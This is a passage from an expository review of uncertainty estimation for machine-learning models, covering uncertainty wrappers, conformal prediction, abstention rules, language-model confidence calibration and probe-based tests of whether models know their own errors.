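A dependable estimate also describes a group rather than an individual case. The leaf for dry roads and nearby pedestrians gives the same 0.3% for everyone in it, including a road worker in the kind of reflective clothing that two of the three cars in the IIHS tests failed to handle. If the tree doesn't split on clothing, the wrapper's estimate is an average across all types of clothing in that leaf.

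This is why the calibration data have to represent real use. Suppose that one calibration image in ten shows a night scene, but half the car's driving is at night. If the tree splits on darkness, the night leaf still has the right error rate, but otherwise every bound is too low. To deal with this, Gerber and colleagues varied the weather evenly in the images that shaped the tree, so that it could learn about rare conditions, but drew the weather for the calibration images from ten years of German records.

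The formula also assumes that cases are independent, and they are often less independent than they look. For example, a hundred consecutive video frames of one pedestrian are closer to one case than to a hundred.

### The comparison with deep ensembles

*Could We Relieve AI/ML Models of the Responsibility of Providing Dependable Uncertainty Estimates?* (Jöckel and Kläs, 2021) compared the wrapper with a leading in-model method, the deep ensemble, on traffic sign recognition. A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. The wrapper could give a bound at a chosen level of confidence, which the ensemble could not, and the path through the wrapper's tree gave a readable reason for each estimate. According to Gerber and colleagues, the study found wrappers most useful in non-ideal conditions, such as when training data are scarce.

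However, the guarantee doesn't really depend on separating the uncertainty estimate from the model. Engineers could sort an ensemble's outputs into bands by the ensemble's confidence, count the errors in each band on fresh data, and apply the same bound. That would amount to a wrapper with the model's confidence as its only quality factor.

Conformal prediction also adds a guarantee to an existing model. It returns a set of answers, such as "speed limit 30 or speed limit 80", that contains the right answer with a given probability. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), the uncertainty wrapper gave the best-calibrated uncertainty for single answers, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For sets of answers, a combination of the two methods adapted best to each case.

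The standard conformal guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, but an engineer has only one. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that when this set is small, the predicted range can easily contain the answer less often than promised. The paper proposes a guarantee for the specific predictor the engineer has built. The wrapper's bound already gives this kind of guarantee, and it is wider when there is less data.

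A second neural network can provide the outside estimate. *Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability* (Mena, Pujol and Vitrià, 2020) describes a method for companies that rent a model over the internet and can't inspect it, such as a service that classifies the sentiment of a text. The second network reads the same text and produces one number, which sets how widely the service's probabilities might vary around their stated values. The system withholds the answers with the most variation. In tests on texts from subject areas new to the service, this uncertainty predicted errors better than the service's own probabilities did. However, the method gives no statistical bound, and the second network is as hard to interpret as the first.

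### Smoother trees

A decision tree has hard boundaries, so its uncertainty estimate can jump when almost nothing has changed, for example when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away and the image falls into a different leaf. Gerber and colleagues tested five ways to smooth these jumps, using simulated images and the widely used detector YOLOv3. One was a random forest, which averages many trees. The other four were single and combined versions of fuzzy and soft trees, which send a borderline image down both branches with a weight for each.

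Researchers often compare uncertainty estimates using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated uncertainty and the result, where a wrong output counts as 1 and a correct one as 0. Lower scores are better. An output with 10% uncertainty has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. A component that always reports the model's average error rate p scores p(1 − p), so an estimate that varies from case to case is only worth having if it scores lower than that.

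The random forest had the best Brier score at 0.119, just ahead of the ordinary tree's 0.122. The fuzzy trees scored about 0.137 and the soft trees about 0.163. Always reporting the average error rate would have scored 0.203. All five methods gave smoother estimates, but they took more computation and made the reasons harder to follow.

Gerber and colleagues also concluded that smoothing makes the estimates much less well calibrated. They split the Brier score into components, including unreliability, which measures how far the estimates are from observed error rates. Unreliability was 0.0007 for the ordinary tree, 0.113 for the forest and 0.162 for the soft tree. But another component implies that the soft tree separated correct from incorrect outputs almost perfectly, which is hard to believe because its overall score was among the worst.

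A more likely explanation is the way this split works. It groups the images that received the same estimate and compares that estimate with the group's error rate. An ordinary tree has a limited number of leaves, so the groups are large. A soft tree can give almost every image its own estimate, which leaves groups of one image with an error rate of either 0% or 100%, so any sensible estimate looks badly calibrated. The overall scores don't have this problem, and they suggest that the other methods lose some accuracy but a random forest does not.

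### Traffic signs and blood cells

A car sees a traffic sign many times as it approaches. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) uses these repeated views to improve both the classification of the sign and the uncertainty estimate. The study added simulated rain, haze, dirt and other defects to series of ten images of German signs. A majority vote over the classifications so far reduced the error rate from 7.9% to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image.

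The team then gave the wrapper new quality factors, including the share of earlier answers that agreed with the vote and the total certainty behind them. These two alone gave the best result. The Brier score fell from 0.066 for the original wrapper on single images to 0.036 for the new one with voting, partly because the answers themselves were better. Compared with a constant estimate, the original wrapper improved the score by only 9%, and the new one by 32%. So for single images, the weather and the state of the lens explained little about which signs the network would get wrong.

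Multiplying the uncertainties of individual images, the simplest way to combine them, produced estimates that were far too low. If two images each have 10% uncertainty, multiplying gives 1%, but that is valid only if the errors are independent. Dirt that hides part of a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next.

The new wrapper's lowest bound on the error rate was 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence, and it applied to two thirds of the cases. That is good for a network with an 8% error rate, but it is 7,200 times one in a million. The team also calculated the bound as if the calibration images were independent, although they came from only 392 original series, each reused 28 times with different simulated conditions.

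Dependence caused a visible problem in a medical application. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) used data from flow cytometry, which passes blood cells one at a time through a laser beam and identifies them by the light they give off. The samples came from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measured events in each. Small neural networks classified the events, and wrappers estimated the uncertainty of each classification. Adding up the results across events gave a range for each cell type's share of a donor's blood.

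The ranges usually contained the true share and tended to be wider where a network had made larger mistakes, but for some samples they were too narrow. The team had calibrated on 2.3 million events from just 33 people, and events from one person's blood have a lot in common. Jöckel and colleagues name this as a likely cause and consider it nearly impossible in practice to collect enough separate blood samples to avoid it.

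IESE both developed the wrapper and ran these tests. The traffic sign and pedestrian studies used simulated conditions, so the wrapper has no published trial of this kind on a car in ordinary traffic.

### What a system does with the estimate

An uncertainty estimate makes a system safer only if the system acts on it. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) studies this for platooning, in which vehicles follow each other closely. The safe gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance. The harder the leader can brake, the larger the gap has to be, and how hard it can brake depends on the friction between its tyres and the road.

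At 72 km/h, a leader on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.8 needs about 25.5 metres to stop. With a coefficient of 1.1, the highest the team considered possible, it needs about 18.5 metres. A follower can stay safe by always assuming a coefficient of 1.1, but on the 0.8 road it then keeps 7 metres more distance than necessary. A learned component could estimate the friction instead. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because the leader can then brake harder than the follower expects.

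Groß and colleagues describe four ways to handle this. An uncertainty supervisor receives one friction value with its uncertainty, and replaces it with 1.1 if the uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit. A safety margin selector receives the uncertainty for every possible value, and picks the lowest friction value whose uncertainty is still acceptable. Each also has an adaptive version, in which the limit depends on the situation. The team allowed an uncertainty of one in 100,000 when a driver was supervising and one in a million otherwise. In simulation, with a reaction time of a tenth of a second, the average gaps were:

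| Method | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Always assume the worst case | 14.7 m |
| Learned estimate with one fixed uncertainty | 13.7 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.3 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.4 m |

The best method shortened the gap by 29%. With a human-like reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the saving fell to 13% because most of the gap covers the delay. The margin selector does better than the supervisor because it can add a little caution where the supervisor has to assume the worst case. If the friction estimates are imprecise and the limit is strict, neither improves on assuming the worst case throughout.

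These figures show how much good estimates could help, but the simulation did not include a real wrapper. Groß and colleagues assumed that the friction errors follow a bell curve of known width, cut off at physical limits, so one can calculate the one-in-a-million point directly. A wrapper that counts errors would need about 300,000 error-free cases per leaf to support the looser limit and 3 million for the stricter one. Engineers who want the shorter gap therefore have to collect that much data or defend an assumption about very rare errors. The team also does not settle how to handle the dependence between successive estimates, which matters because a follower relies on a new one many times a minute.

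### Why not retrain the model?

If a monitor can predict when the detector will be wrong, it may seem wasteful not to use the same knowledge to correct the detector. A good enough detector would leave the monitor with nothing to predict.

Information that helps predict a model's errors should sometimes be used to improve the model itself. Many errors in one leaf may mean that the training data contained too few rainy images, and adding more may fix the problem. Similarly, the earlier images in the traffic sign study helped both to predict errors and to get the answer right. It makes sense to use them to improve the answers first and then estimate the remaining uncertainty, as Groß and colleagues did.

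Retraining cannot help when the input doesn't contain the answer. If mud covers the part of the lens where a pedestrian would appear, a dirt sensor can report that the image is unreliable, but training cannot enable the detector to tell whether someone is there. Kläs's point about different inputs answers the objection in this case. Suppose the detector is wrong on one in five images in a leaf, and nothing distinguishes those images from the rest. The error rate is useful for deciding how fast to drive, but it can't be used to correct the detector's answers. Reversing every answer to a yes-or-no question would make the detector wrong on four in five images, and would help only if the original error rate were above 50%.

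The blood study by Jöckel and colleagues has an example of each situation. In sample 18, the network misclassified a cluster of cells that a human expert could have sorted correctly from the same measurements, so a better model would have helped. In sample 28, two types of cell overlapped in the measurements, and neither the network nor an expert could have separated them reliably without a new blood draw or different chemical markers. Sample 26 shows a third situation, in which wrong human labels led the wrapper to report high uncertainty for cells that the network had probably classified correctly. Retraining the network on those labels would have made it worse.

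A wrapper can help engineers decide what to retrain, but they will need to recalibrate it afterwards because the old bounds describe the old model's errors. Images used for retraining can no longer serve as fresh data for this.

Each round of retraining also tends to remove the errors that the quality factors predict best. In the blood study, the networks for B cells and T cells were already very accurate, and quality factors beyond the basic measurements did not improve their uncertainty estimates. The weather, the lens and the location may not explain the errors that remain in a good model. To predict those errors, a wrapper would need another source of information, most obviously the model itself.

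## The case for letting the model assess itself

A detector has to process the whole image to find a pedestrian, and some of what it computes may show how hard the image was. For example, "pedestrian" and "signpost" may have had nearly equal scores, or a half-hidden figure may have matched only a few of the features typical of a person. A wrapper that receives only the weather and the distance has no access to this information.

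Self-assessment also needs no second system. Engineers don't have to list quality factors, install a rain sensor or maintain another network, and every output comes with an estimate. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) describes uncertainty estimation as building "self-assessment" mechanisms for learned models. It adds that an accurate estimator implicitly describes the conditions in which the model works properly. That would be valuable for a learned component, because nobody can fully write those conditions down. The National Academies committee also named self-assessment as one of two routes to safer systems.

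### Four ways to get an estimate from the model

The cheapest estimate is the network's own output probability. A classifier computes a score for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two possible answers, the confidence in the higher-scoring one is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the difference between the scores and T, the temperature, is normally 1. If "pedestrian" scores 4 and "no pedestrian" scores 1, the confidence is 95%.

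Raw confidences are often too high. Temperature scaling corrects them after training. Engineers take labelled images that the network has not trained on and choose the temperature at which confidence best matches the results. At a temperature of 2.5, the same two scores give 77%. This requires one extra number and some labelled data, and it never changes the network's answer, because the higher score stays higher. But with two possible answers, the order of the confidences also stays the same, so the AUROC does not improve. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) also concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

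A Bayesian neural network takes into account that many settings of the weights could have fitted the training data. In principle, engineers calculate how plausible each setting is, average the predictions from all the settings, and use the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The exact calculation is impossible for a large network, so they approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout, for instance, runs the network several times on the same image, with a different random part switched off each time. Training takes about as much computation as for an ordinary network, but each image requires several runs, which is a drawback in a car that has to react in a fraction of a second.

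A deep ensemble gets its spread of answers from several networks trained separately. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. Rabanser's alternative uses less computation by saving copies of a single network at different stages of its training and comparing their answers. An answer that kept changing late in training is less reliable than one that settled early.

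Disagreement within an ensemble can be either a self-assessment or an outside estimate, depending on how the networks are used. If a car acts on the average of five networks, their disagreement is a self-assessment. If it acts on one network's answer and uses the other four only as a check, those four are an outside monitor. This distinction matters less for safety than whether the five networks make the same mistakes, which they may well do after learning from the same images.

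Engineers can also run the model on labelled cases, record which ones it gets right, and train an additional confidence output to predict success. This resembles building a wrapper, except that the confidence output uses the network's internal computation instead of quality factors people chose. Training it requires a large record of successes and failures, and a new record whenever the model changes.

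The methods pick up different kinds of uncertainty. According to Sicking and colleagues, output probabilities mostly capture uncertainty in the data, such as a blurred shape that could be either a person or a post. Dropout and ensembles mostly capture uncertainty from having too little training data. The best current systems often combine the methods.

### When to abstain

The simplest use of a self-estimate is abstention, in which the model withholds a doubtful answer and the system passes the case to a person, a slower model or a safe default. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the theory to work that Chow published in 1970. Chow's rule compares two costs. If u is the chance that the answer is wrong, answering has an expected cost of u times the cost of an error, while abstaining has a fixed cost. The model should therefore abstain when

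u > cost of abstaining / cost of an error

*Odds Law* (2026) gives the same rule in terms of confidence. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 1 minus this ratio.

Sicking and colleagues mention a factory where a vision model checks products for surface damage and passes doubtful ones to a human inspector. Suppose shipping a damaged product costs €200 and an inspection costs €2. The inspection costs 1% as much as the mistake, so the inspector should see every product for which the model's uncertainty is above 1%.

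Now take 10,000 products with calibrated uncertainties: 0.1% for 6,000 of them, 0.4% for 2,500, 3% for 1,000 and 20% for 500. For simplicity, assume that every error is a missed defect and that the inspector makes none. The answer rate is the share of products on which the model gives an answer. (Many papers, including *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026), call it coverage.)

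| The model abstains above | Answer rate | Errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 146 | 1.46% | €29,200 |
| 10% uncertainty | 95% | 46 | 0.48% | €10,200 |
| 1% uncertainty (Chow's rule) | 85% | 16 | 0.19% | €6,200 |
| 0.2% uncertainty | 60% | 6 | 0.10% | €9,200 |
| Inspect everything | 0% | 0 | n/a | €20,000 |

The first 500 inspections prevent 100 errors. Moving the limit from 1% to 0.2% takes another 2,500 inspections and prevents only 10 more. Sicking and colleagues imagine a factory that requires fewer than one in 10,000 products to leave with a defect. In this example, only inspecting every product would achieve that, because even the 6,000 easiest products include six errors. Abstention can make errors very rare only if the model's uncertainty picks out cases in which the model is almost never wrong.

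Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are right. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested abstention on support requests, with an error costing five times as much as passing the ticket to a person. At that ratio, Chow's rule is to abstain when the chance of an error is above 20%. When the study applied a fixed break-even rule to language models in seven set-ups, the rule sent every ticket to a person, which prevented errors but left the models no tickets to classify. For four classifiers trained on the task, the study chose the abstention thresholds by adding up the costs on held-out data, and this saved money.

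Engineers can choose the limit this way without calibrated probabilities, as long as higher confidence goes with fewer errors and new cases resemble the held-out ones.

Abstention is also open to abuse. Rabanser shows that a model's owner can make the model uncertain about chosen cases while keeping its accuracy high. A lender could use this to turn away a group of applicants and present the refusals as caution. Rabanser proposes a defence that combines calibration audits with a cryptographic proof that the audited model is the one in use, so even a self-estimate may need an outside check.

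### The 2022 finding on language models

The best-known early evidence for self-assessment in language models comes from Anthropic. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measured two probabilities in models with up to 52 billion parameters.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being right. The model first answers a question. The researchers then put the question and answer into a new prompt, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and read off the probability that the model assigns to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, calibration was reasonably good. On short questions, showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers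 in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

The question format mattered a lot. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it gives any answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict these labels, so P(IK) is a trained confidence output. They trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. The AUROC shows how well each version separated the questions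 that the 52-billion-parameter model could usually answer from those it couldn't:

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Even the version trained only on trivia did better than guessing on every task. The probabilities transferred less well and were mostly too low on new tasks. Training on four tasks improved the ranking on maths word problems, which neither version had trained on, but turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

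P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model had a P(IK) of 18%. Adding the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame raised it to 78%. A different kind of test is needed to tell whether P(IK) reflects something particular to the model or just how hard a question is for any model.

Most of these results are for models trained only to predict text. Models that Anthropic had trained further on human feedback, to make them helpful and harmless, gave probabilities that looked badly calibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests.

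### Stated confidence in 2025 and 2026

Companies that sell access to language models often withhold the models' internal probabilities, so in many recent studies researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were right. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people.

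One of the tests, LifeEval, gives the model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the chance that the guess is within a certain number of years. US life tables give the true chance. When the range was one year, the average stated confidence was 34%, but the true chance was under 10%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better across LifeEval as a whole, with an average calibration error of about 4 percentage points, against 15 for the others. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports a similar advantage in 33 of 36 comparisons and attributes it to the way these models adjust their confidence as they reason.

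Newer models still vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores, where lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who scored 0.105 with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models, came last at 0.367.

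Long tasks are harder to judge than quiz questions. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 substantial programming tasks as agents. Another instance of the same model then estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt or by reviewing the finished code without running it:

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
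|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reading the finished code did not improve the ranking and may have made it worse, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code raised the reviewers' confidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, rescaling the estimates reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The average estimate would then be correct, but the estimates would give an engineer little help in deciding which of the 100 solutions to check. On 1,140 shorter Python tasks, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found that every model tested overestimated its own success.

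*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, November 2026) reports an even harder test. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis, choosing only those it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed those already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's stated chances averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it settled nine. Stating 50% for every conjecture would have earned a better Brier score.

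The order of its estimates was much more useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures (24%) that it had given at least a 75% chance, but only five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with limited time should therefore start at the top of the model's list and ignore the percentages. However, there were only nine successes, and some of them share a method of proof, so the true value of the ranking could be quite different.

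Asking a model for a percentage may also be a poor way to learn what information it has about its own reliability. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models' ratings of the effort a task needs, and of their ability to do it, predicted correct answers better than their stated confidence did, especially on harder tasks. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) argues that a model's internal states already hold a weak signal of whether its answer is right, but that its stated confidence does not reflect this signal faithfully. After the model was trained to express the signal, it more often reported low confidence when it was wrong, and its reasoning was no less accurate. These results support the idea that models hold useful information about their own reliability, but they are also a reason not to rely on simply asking a model how confident it is.

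### A system that checks its own certification

Self-assessment can also apply to a whole system. A regulator certifies a drone for certain conditions, but its parts later wear out and its surroundings change, so somebody has to decide whether it can keep flying. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the drone's own software should decide, since a highly autonomous system will probably have no human operator, let alone a regulator, who can step in quickly. One intended use is robots that inspect oil rigs and wind turbines at sea.

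The software would compare two descriptions, a safety model and a self model. The safety model sets out the limits within which the regulator approved the system. The self model describes each part and how it should behave, and the software updates it as parts degrade. For example, if a sensor is meant to report 20 times a second and now reports only 10, the software can identify the sensor as faulty. Monitors then check whether the fault takes the system outside its approved limits.

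Fisher and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that must send its flight status to the ground at least once a second:

1. The drone's health sensors detect damage to the antenna, and the self model records that the antenna no longer works.
2. A monitor deduces that the drone cannot send its status, which breaks the rule, and alerts the decision-making software.
3. The software checks whether the antenna has lost only its ability to receive. If so, the drone can still obey the rule and carry on.
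4. If not, the software looks for another way to continue safely. If there is none, the drone makes an emergency landing.

The name "self-certification" is a little misleading, because Fisher and colleagues expect the system only to check whether its existing certificate still applies, not to issue itself a new one.

This differs from a confidence score, which estimates from past data how likely an output is to be wrong. A self-certifying system deduces from written rules whether its approved conditions still hold, and engineers can verify the monitors mathematically. The monitors are also separate from the parts they check, so the design resembles a separate checker more than its name suggests.

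It has a similar weakness. A rule can specify how often a camera must deliver an image, but not what every pedestrian looks like. Fisher and colleagues point out that it is often harder to catch a sensor that reports on time but with wrong values. A drone could pass all its checks while its detector misreads every image. The paper sets out an architecture but does not test it on a real system.

### Overconfidence far from the training data

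The main weakness of self-assessment is that a model may stay confident on inputs unlike anything in its training data. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) tested this on artificial data with known class probabilities. Each case was a point on a plane, and its distance from the centre determined its probability of belonging to each of two classes. The paper compared four deep-learning methods, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, with two Bayesian methods that don't use neural networks.

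All six were fairly well calibrated on points like those in the training data, most of which lay within about 30 units of the centre. On points 80 to 120 units away, and on others 700 to 1,000 units away, the deep-learning methods mostly gave one class a probability of nearly 100%, with almost no uncertainty, and more training data did not help. A Gaussian process, one of the two other Bayesian methods, gave about 50% with high uncertainty, as one would want where there are no data.

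The cause is probably how these networks extrapolate. They used ReLU, a common building block that makes a network's scores change in a straight line once an input is far enough from the training data. The difference between the scores then keeps growing. A difference of 3 at a distance of 30 gives 95% confidence under the softmax formula. If the difference grows in proportion to distance, it reaches 9 at a distance of 90, and the confidence rises to 99.99%. Temperature scaling only delays this. At a temperature of 2.5, the confidence at a distance of 90 is still 97%. An ensemble helps only if its members disagree, and here they nearly always went to the same extreme.

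Such a model would not abstain under Chow's rule, because its uncertainty estimate would be close to zero. Choosing the rejection threshold on held-out data would not help if those data contain no such inputs.

Defenders of self-assessment can reply that two-dimensional toy data are a poor guide to camera images. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising, and suggest that the methods may work better on data with fixed limits. Pixel brightness has such limits, so no image can be 30 times as far out as the training data, as some of the test points were. When the team replaced ReLU with tanh, whose output is bounded, three of the four methods sometimes became less certain far from the data without losing accuracy. Language models are not inevitably overconfident either, since Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) was mostly too low on new tasks.

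A more practical reply is to combine the model's confidence with another check for unfamiliar data. Grefsrud and colleagues call anomaly detection an obvious choice for this, and SMIRK already uses a separate network for it. An engineer could let the anomaly detector reject unfamiliar images and use the pedestrian detector's own confidence for the rest. This loses the advantage of needing no second system, and it won't catch an unfamiliar image that the anomaly detector accepts. It preserves the central claim that, on familiar inputs, a model contains information about its own errors that an outside system cannot recover.

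## Whether a model knows more about its own errors than an outsider can

Kadavath and colleagues trained a language model to predict which questions it would get right, and its predictions were much better than guesses. That doesn't show that the model had special information about itself, because an outsider can also make such predictions by reading the questions. Almost any language model can name the author of *Hamlet*, for example, but few can name the mayor of a small town in 1931.

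Self-assessment has a special advantage only if the model holds privileged knowledge, meaning information about its own correctness that an outside observer cannot recover. Suppose two models are asked to name a town's mayor, and only one was trained on a list of the town's mayors. An outsider who sees only the question can't tell which model will answer correctly, but the internal states of the model trained on the list may contain a trace of the name.

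Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, also take computation into account. They say that a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. Their counterexample is a person who looks at a thermometer and reports a fever. The report is correct, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Similarly, a language model that rereads its own answer and judges it implausible is not introspecting in this sense if a second model could do so just as well.

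### Linear probes and the test for privileged knowledge

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, test for privileged knowledge as follows:

1. A target model answers thousands of questions, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They train a predictor on the target's own internal states for each question. This is the self-probe.
3. They train an outside probe on a different model's internal states for the same questions. It also has to predict whether the target will be right.
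4. They compare the two on new questions. If the self-probe does better, the target's states contain something that the other model's states do not.

The predictors are usually linear probes. As a language model processes a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the case of Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

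p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b))

The h values are the layer's numbers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The language model itself does not change.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) keeps its probe linear because a more powerful classifier might find a complicated pattern that does not correspond to anything the model represents. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so it succeeds only if the information is already there in a simple form. Its success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

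### Two large models predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran a version of this test on Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two open models of about the same size. They trained the language models themselves, rather than probes, to predict correctness. Each model learned from about 10,000 questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and predicted both its own correctness and the other model's. In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the answer being judged.

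| Predictor | Target | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen was the better predictor of both models. This is expected when the answer is visible, because Qwen gets more MMLU questions right (83.5% against 78.3%) and can recognise some of Llama's mistakes. Averaged over the two targets, self-prediction scores slightly higher than prediction by the other model when the predictor sees only the question (0.755 against 0.743), and slightly lower when it also sees the answer (0.813 against 0.830). Neither difference suggests that the models have much privileged knowledge of their own errors.

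Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy, which is less informative here. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama answers correctly about 78% of the time, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would have done as well as either.

Training could have overwritten any knowledge the models had of themselves, so the team also tested five smaller models without it. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models' answers. For example, its AUROC on Gemma 3 4B's answers was 0.822, compared with 0.587 for Gemma itself.

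An outsider can also learn from the records of many models. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models, including its own, and another on its own results alone. The first copy predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better (0.867) than the second (0.835). It had about eight times as many results to learn from, but an outside predictor can collect records that a model examining only itself cannot. The first copy also predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better (0.849) than Llama's own untrained P(True), the probability Llama gave that its answer was true (0.584).

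When the team moved the predictor from MMLU to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its ranking remained good but its average calibration error rose to about 10 percentage points. Recalibrating it on 5% of the new data reduced the error to about 3 points.

### How agreement between models hides the effect

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that tests like this one could miss privileged knowledge. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with three datasets that test factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two that test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The probes read each model's states at the end of the question, before the model began to answer.

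On the full test sets, the self-probes had no clear advantage. Outside probes did as well for all three models in mathematics, and for Llama and Qwen on factual questions. Gemma's self-probe was slightly ahead on factual questions, but Gemma's states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models. This suggests that its lead comes from representing questions more informatively.

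The full test sets are a problem because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. On TriviaQA's 10,000 questions, Llama and Qwen differed on 2,320. An outsider who knew exactly which questions Qwen would get right could therefore use that list to predict Llama's results with 77% accuracy, without knowing anything about Llama in particular.

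An invented example shows how this can hide a real advantage. The models "agree" here if both are right or both are wrong.

| Questions | Number | Self-probe correct | Outside probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 8,000 | 6,400 (80%) | 6,480 (81%) |
| Models differ | 2,000 | 1,100 (55%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| All | 10,000 | 7,500 (75.0%) | 7,480 (74.8%) |

On questions where the models differ, the self-probe is five percentage points more accurate than the outside probe. Those questions are only a fifth of the total, so this adds one point to its overall accuracy. The outside probe makes up nearly all of that point because it is slightly better at recognising hard questions.

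Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared the probes only on questions where the two models differed, but trained them on all the questions. If they had trained the probes only on the differing questions, an outside probe could have scored well by predicting the other model's success and reversing that prediction.

On these questions, the self-probe did better for every model on every factual dataset. The advantage was about 5%, but this is not five points of AUROC. It is the share of the distance between the outside probe's score and a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

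share closed = (self − outside) / (1 − outside)

If the outside probe scores 0.50 and the self-probe 0.525, the share is 5%. In a further analysis that also included a larger model, the actual differences for the three small models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the published figures imply an outside score of about 0.50 and a self-probe score of about 0.53, so even the self-probe was little better than guessing. These scores are averages over the layers. With the best layer for each probe, the self-probe's advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.08.

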